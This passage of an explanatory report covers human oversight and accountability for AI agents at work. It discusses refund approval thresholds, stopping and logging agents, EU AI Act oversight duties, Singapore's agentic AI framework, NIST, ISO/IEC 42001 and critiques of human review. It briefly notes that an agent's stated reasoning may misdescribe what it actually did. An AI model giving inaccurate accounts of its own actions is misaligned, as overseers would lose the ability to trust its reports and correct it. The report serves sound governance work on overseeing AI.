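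An approval threshold sets which actions need a person's agreement. A €100 threshold on single refunds is easy to avoid, since a €180 refund can be split into two of €90, and it does little to limit the total. If the refund agent can handle 200 requests a day, it can still pay out €20,000 a day without approval. If a dishonest customer found wording that always worked and somebody checked the payments once a week, the shop could lose up to €140,000 before anyone noticed. A cap of €3,000 a day on the agent's total payments would reduce that to €21,000.

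Escalation rules determine who gets a case that the agent or the adviser can't settle. They should also cover what happens when nobody answers. IMDA suggests refusing an action by default if the human supervisor can't be reached, which is sensible for deleting a database. For refunds, this would mean turning customers down because the shop had no supervisor available, so it would be better to hold the request and tell the customer when to expect a decision.

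Agents can also take conflicting actions. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. If no person is responsible for resolving such conflicts, the company promises the customer a refund and then refuses to pay it.

Logs let investigators reconstruct what happened. IMDA recommends recording each step of an agent's work and ensuring that nobody can delete records of failures. The shop should also log what the adviser did, including whether they opened the warehouse's record. Otherwise, if a refund was wrong, an investigator would have a detailed account of the agent's part but would know only that the adviser clicked to approve it.

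An organisation that stops an agent needs people to take over its work. If the refund agent halts after accepting a return but before issuing the refund, the customer is left without the wardrobe or the money, so somebody has to find and finish such cases. The shop also needs people who can still process refunds by hand. IMDA warns that when agents take over the entry-level tasks on which new staff used to learn, a company may lose the ability to work without agents.

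Stopping an AI agent should be easier than restarting it. Any adviser should be able to stop the refund agent if they suspect a problem, but only the refunds manager should restart it, after finding out what went wrong. An adviser who turns out to be mistaken should not have to apologise for the delay, or the next adviser will hesitate to stop the agent.

Of these devices, review after a failure comes closest to what Bovens calls a forum, provided that the reviewer can question managers as well as advisers. The chart therefore assigns the review to the auditor, who had no part in choosing the agent or its limits, and makes the finance director accountable for ensuring that it takes place.

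### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires several of these devices for "high-risk" systems and divides the duties between providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them.

Article 14 concerns design. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system "in a safe state". For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

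According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So an AI agent that watches another agent can't fill this role. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend it and tell the authorities. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

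The four conditions for overseers come close to what Cherns and Mumford wanted, because they pair authority with the means to use it. But Article 26 does not specify how many cases one person may oversee, how long a check should take, what level of competence is enough or who inside the company answers for a missed error. It explicitly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Six months is also a short time to keep logs if a company is audited only once a year.

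A company can easily meet the wording of a human oversight requirement without fulfilling its purpose. The privacy association IAPP observes that teams asked for evidence of human oversight "point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough". A chart shows that someone holds the position, but not that they have the training, authority or time to do the job.

Article 14 also addresses automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but only by requiring providers to help overseers "remain aware" of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the requirement is hard to enforce. In the refund case, the context includes the number of drafts waiting for the adviser, which the shop controls and the provider may not know.

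Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
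| Systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, including older ones |

Under the rule for older systems, a recruitment system that a company buys in November 2027 could be exempt from the duties for years, unless its supplier significantly changes the design. How many agents the law covers will depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. The Commission's guidelines, which must now cover both articles, could settle this and some other open points.

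The amendment also weakened a wider duty on companies that provide or use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, whatever the risk, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

The refund agent and the invoice agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. IAPP explains that classification depends on a system's purpose and how the company uses it. It contrasts a chatbot that answers general staff questions with systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most of the office work that companies now give to agents is closer to the chatbot's work, so companies have to write their own rules for it.

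### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance covers all kinds of AI agents but creates no new legal duties. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its type. IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

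IMDA divides responsibility for AI agents between four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and set limits on their data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and security teams test them for vulnerabilities. Users follow the policies, attend training and report problems. The organisation as a whole stays accountable for what its agents do, and should define its suppliers' obligations in its contracts.

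These duties fall on groups, however, and don't identify a person who can answer an auditor's questions. IMDA says each agent should have its own identity, listed in a central register and linked to an accountable party, which may be a person, a department or another agent. If the register lists only a supervising agent, the organisation would have to follow the chain until it reached a person.

PwC Singapore, part of the accountancy network PwC, uses AI agents to draft sections of internal reports. The owner of each use is accountable for whether it is appropriate and properly overseen. A risk team advises on controls, and the developers maintain the system and watch for changes in the model. Subject specialists check and approve the text. If a false figure got through, PwC would at least know who had checked the text and who had decided to automate the drafting.

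IMDA wants a person to approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions before they are taken, and it lists payments as irreversible. Taken literally, this would require approval for every €10 refund, but IMDA also describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need approval. The company has to choose that amount, and IMDA gives no method for choosing it.

The advice on what approvers should see is less convincing. IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs or raw data. This prevents overload, but IMDA also warns that an agent's stated reasoning may not accurately describe what it did. Even a short request should therefore include some evidence from a source other than the agent, such as the warehouse's count.

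IMDA suggests that companies may ask for a written reason before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. Asking for a reason in both cases avoids the problem the recruiting director described, of having to defend a decision only when it disagrees with the system.

The most useful addition is to audit the overseers as well as the agents. IMDA proposes tracking how long people take over each decision and how often they override the agent, since a low override rate may mean that they approve everything. It may also mean that the agent makes few errors. If 1% of drafts are wrong, an adviser who checks 50 a week and catches every error will still have nothing to override in about three weeks out of five. A complete lack of overrides would become suspicious only after around 300 drafts, or six weeks. Planting a few errors could show much sooner whether an adviser is careful.

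### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

Two older documents were written for AI in general rather than for agents specifically. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies and processes that govern an organisation's use of AI. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

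| Subject | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Document roles and lines of communication; executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Top management assigns responsibilities and authority, and makes them known |
| Work shared with AI | Define and distinguish people's roles in working with AI and overseeing it | Define processes for using AI responsibly |
| Suppliers | Plan for failures in other companies' AI and data | Divide responsibilities between the organisation, its suppliers, partners and customers |
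| Logs and stopping | Assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that doesn't behave as intended | Record events at least while the system is in use |
| After a failure | Track incidents, respond to them and tell the people affected | Correct the problem, deal with its causes and check that the correction worked |

Both documents require an organisation to make decisions but mostly let it choose their content. A shop could meet the NIST outcome on roles with the refund chart, or with a much worse one that made advisers answer for everything. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it could also omit some of the listed controls if it justified the omission. A certificate is therefore evidence that the shop has a process for assigning and reviewing responsibility, but the auditor does not have to find out how many wrong refunds the advisers catch.

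ISO's requirement to check whether a correction worked is easy to overlook. After an overpayment, many companies would require a second signature and close the case. The standard would also require them to check later whether the second signature had prevented further overpayments.

### HAIF, an operating model for mixed teams

Laws and standards rarely set rules for a team's day-to-day work. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), short for Human-AI Integration Framework, proposes such rules, mainly for software teams that plan their work in short cycles. Under these rules, every piece of AI output has a named human owner, every delegation to AI is explicit and reversible, the team budgets time for checking, and people regularly do some of the delegated work themselves to keep their skills.

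A team sorts each task into one of four tiers, or bars AI from it altogether.

| Tier | What the AI does | How people check | A possible use for refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Supports a person's work | While doing the work | Suggesting a reply to an angry customer |
| 2. Supervised | Produces a result | Full review before use | Drafting refunds above €100 |
| 3. Monitored | Produces results | A sample afterwards, starting at 20%, and automatic checks | Paying refunds up to €100 |
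| 4. Bounded | Works alone within set limits | Monitoring of the limits, and periodic audits | Refunding a delivery fee when a parcel is late |

A task's tier depends on how well-defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has performed that kind of task for that team. This is the probation period that some people at Google wanted, applied to each task separately. Moving up takes at least three cycles from Tier 1, five from Tier 2 and eight from Tier 3, so with two-week cycles an agent needs at least 32 weeks to reach the top tier. Any team member can move a task down immediately, without approval.

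HAIF's best idea is to make teams slow to trust the agent and quick to withdraw trust, because pressure to save time pushes them the other way. Its use of cycle counts is weaker. A team that gave the AI three tasks of one kind per cycle would have only 15 results after five cycles, and even if all 15 were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. The rule would be much safer for a refund agent, which would produce hundreds of results in the same time. HAIF should also require a minimum number of checked results.

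HAIF has not been tested in the field. Bara demonstrates it with an invented six-person software team and lists case studies and controlled experiments as future work. The overhead of about 45 minutes per cycle comes from the same scenario and excludes the checking itself, which for supervised work may take 30 to 60% of the effort the task previously required. Bara acknowledges this and describes the thresholds as estimates.

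The invented team also departs from the framework. It puts its user documentation in Tier 2, although the closest row of HAIF's decision table gives Tier 1, and the documentation then needs heavy revision. The table rules out AI for the script that moves live customer data, but the team lets AI assist with it. This suggests that a real team with a deadline may struggle to follow the table.

Bara acknowledges two larger gaps in HAIF. It assumes that a person hands over a task and gets back a result, which does not describe a consultant who develops a strategy over 40 exchanges with an AI. It also excludes chains of agents that delegate to each other, because Bara wants accountability to end with a natural person.

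### Whether to name one owner

RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary by the social scientist Nelson Lim, recommends that companies put one person's name on record for each AI system, "not a committee", and hold that person accountable for how well it works and for what goes wrong. It also recommends putting a senior executive in charge of ethical use and deciding for each task whether a person approves the AI's decisions or supervises and steps in when necessary.

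Each member of a committee can assume that another member is watching the agent. Bara adds that if accountability belongs to a process rather than a person, nobody has enough reason to maintain the quality of the checks.

The September 2026 advice from MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG's expert panel went further and called for a named human for every decision. The difference between an owner for every system and an owner for every decision matters with agents. If the shop attached a name to each of 200 small refunds a day, it would recreate the signature rule from the invoice case. A system's owner can reasonably answer for its limits, tests and error rate without having seen any particular refund.

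The main objection is that an owner without time, knowledge or power only takes the blame. RAND's own example supports this. After an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, people argued over whether Uber, the system's manufacturer or the safety driver was at fault. The case ended five years later when the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, although the automated system had also failed to identify the victim and brake. The driver had the clearest duty to watch and was the easiest to hold responsible, but giving the driver that duty did not prevent the death.

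RAND supports its proposal with a finding that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This matches Skitka and colleagues' flight simulations, in which participants made the decisions themselves. The finding is therefore a good reason to hold the adviser accountable for checking a large refund, but it does not show that an executive named in a register will watch an agent more closely.

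Hardly anyone on either side defends an owner with no power. Bara insists on a named owner for everything but also warns against naming one "pro forma", since the owner needs "time, skill, and authority to reject". The two sides disagree about what should happen when a company can't or won't provide these. RAND's rule would still require a name. The objectors would rather leave the space on the chart empty than fill it with the wrong name, because the gap at least shows that something is missing.

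A company could avoid that choice by letting people refuse ownership. The proposed owner of the refund agent would first see its error rate, its limits and the hours available for checking, and then accept or decline in writing. If nobody competent accepts, the agent is not ready to run. HAIF has a similar rule that a task without an owner can't go to the AI. Ownership should also end when the owner changes jobs, and the agent should stop unless somebody else takes it on, because agents can easily keep running after the people who asked for them have moved on.

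RAND also recommends introducing an AI system like a new employee, and predicts that AI treated as a teammate is more likely to become one. Starting the system on less critical tasks is sound advice. Calling it a teammate is harder to recommend after the ALEX-3 experiment, even though the experiment's main result rests on a small subgroup. According to BCG's summary, the researchers advise redesigning work to pair AI output with human judgement.

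### Green's critique of human oversight

Green (2021) disputes an assumption that all these texts share, that people can oversee AI if they are told to. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. The policies also create false confidence in this oversight, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. The agency and the vendor can then avoid accountability, while blame falls on the staff who operate the system.

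The second flaw is that human oversight can give managers a reason to launch a faulty agent. If the furniture shop knew that its agent wrongly refused one valid claim in ten, it ought to repair the agent or not use it. But a manager can argue for launching it anyway on the grounds that the advisers will catch the wrong refusals. The shop then relies on checks that nobody has tested, and it relies on them more when the agent is weaker.

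Green proposes to replace this with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A company has no electorate, but it could still require the justification and evidence. For example, before launch, the refunds manager would have to show the finance director how many planted errors the advisers caught while working at their normal pace.

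Human oversight may be easier than Green implies. Bara argues that reviewers need not be better than the AI at producing a result, because verifying one is generally easier. A reviewer can verify a refund by checking the warehouse's record to see whether the wardrobe came back, but a prediction, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, is hard to verify because no record available at the time contains the answer. Governments use many algorithms that make such predictions, so Green's pessimism is better founded for these than for invoices.

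Another reply to Green is that the quality of oversight depends on its conditions, and rules can demand better ones. Lung specialists who could examine a scan from several angles questioned the AI's suggestions more than colleagues who had flatter images. Article 26 and IMDA's audits of overseers both go further than requiring a human in the process. Green's argument still applies to them, because Article 26 does not require anyone to prove that overseers catch errors, and IMDA only recommends measures from which a company might guess whether they do.

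People also do more than correct errors. A customer refused a refund may want to explain that the courier lost the parcel, and needs someone who will listen and can change the decision. That is a good reason to keep the appeal row in the chart even if the agent is more accurate than the advisers, but only if the person given the job can overturn the refusal, unlike the bank staff who had to explain loan decisions they could not alter.

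### Evidence that protocols improve results

Very few of these protocols would pass Green's test. The component with the strongest experimental support is making people accountable for the accuracy of their own decisions, but that evidence comes from simulated tasks with much simpler automation. HAIF has no results from real teams. The high-risk duties in the AI Act do not yet apply, so nobody can have measured their effect.

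Singapore's framework includes more than a dozen company cases, but those that give results mostly report savings. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how realistic human review was. An agent now settles the lowest-risk 60% alone, and a sample is checked every two weeks. The agent needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the rest. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Cyber Sierra reports that its agents cut the work of completing a security questionnaire from over 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither case gives an error rate before or after the change, although Dayos's regular checks should produce one.

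The framework's best evidence concerns testing before launch. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. In a trial on social assistance applications, the agent often included unnecessary personal details. The testers read the record of its reasoning and found that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it received. This shows that testers can use trials and logs to find a fault and identify a possible remedy, but the case study does not report how much the remedy helped.

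Newer company rules have similar gaps. Amazon's requirement for extra reviews on its shopping systems had a 90-day limit, so failures could be compared before, during and after it. Amazon has not published such a comparison, and an outsider would find it hard to separate the effect of the reviews from that of the extra care people take after a bad month.

From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will apply to some recruitment systems but not to similar ones already in use. Researchers could compare how often overseers of each kind catch planted errors. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that expect to fail the new rules have a reason to install their systems early. The Act's delayed start gives researchers time to measure the same companies before the duties begin, which could reduce this problem.
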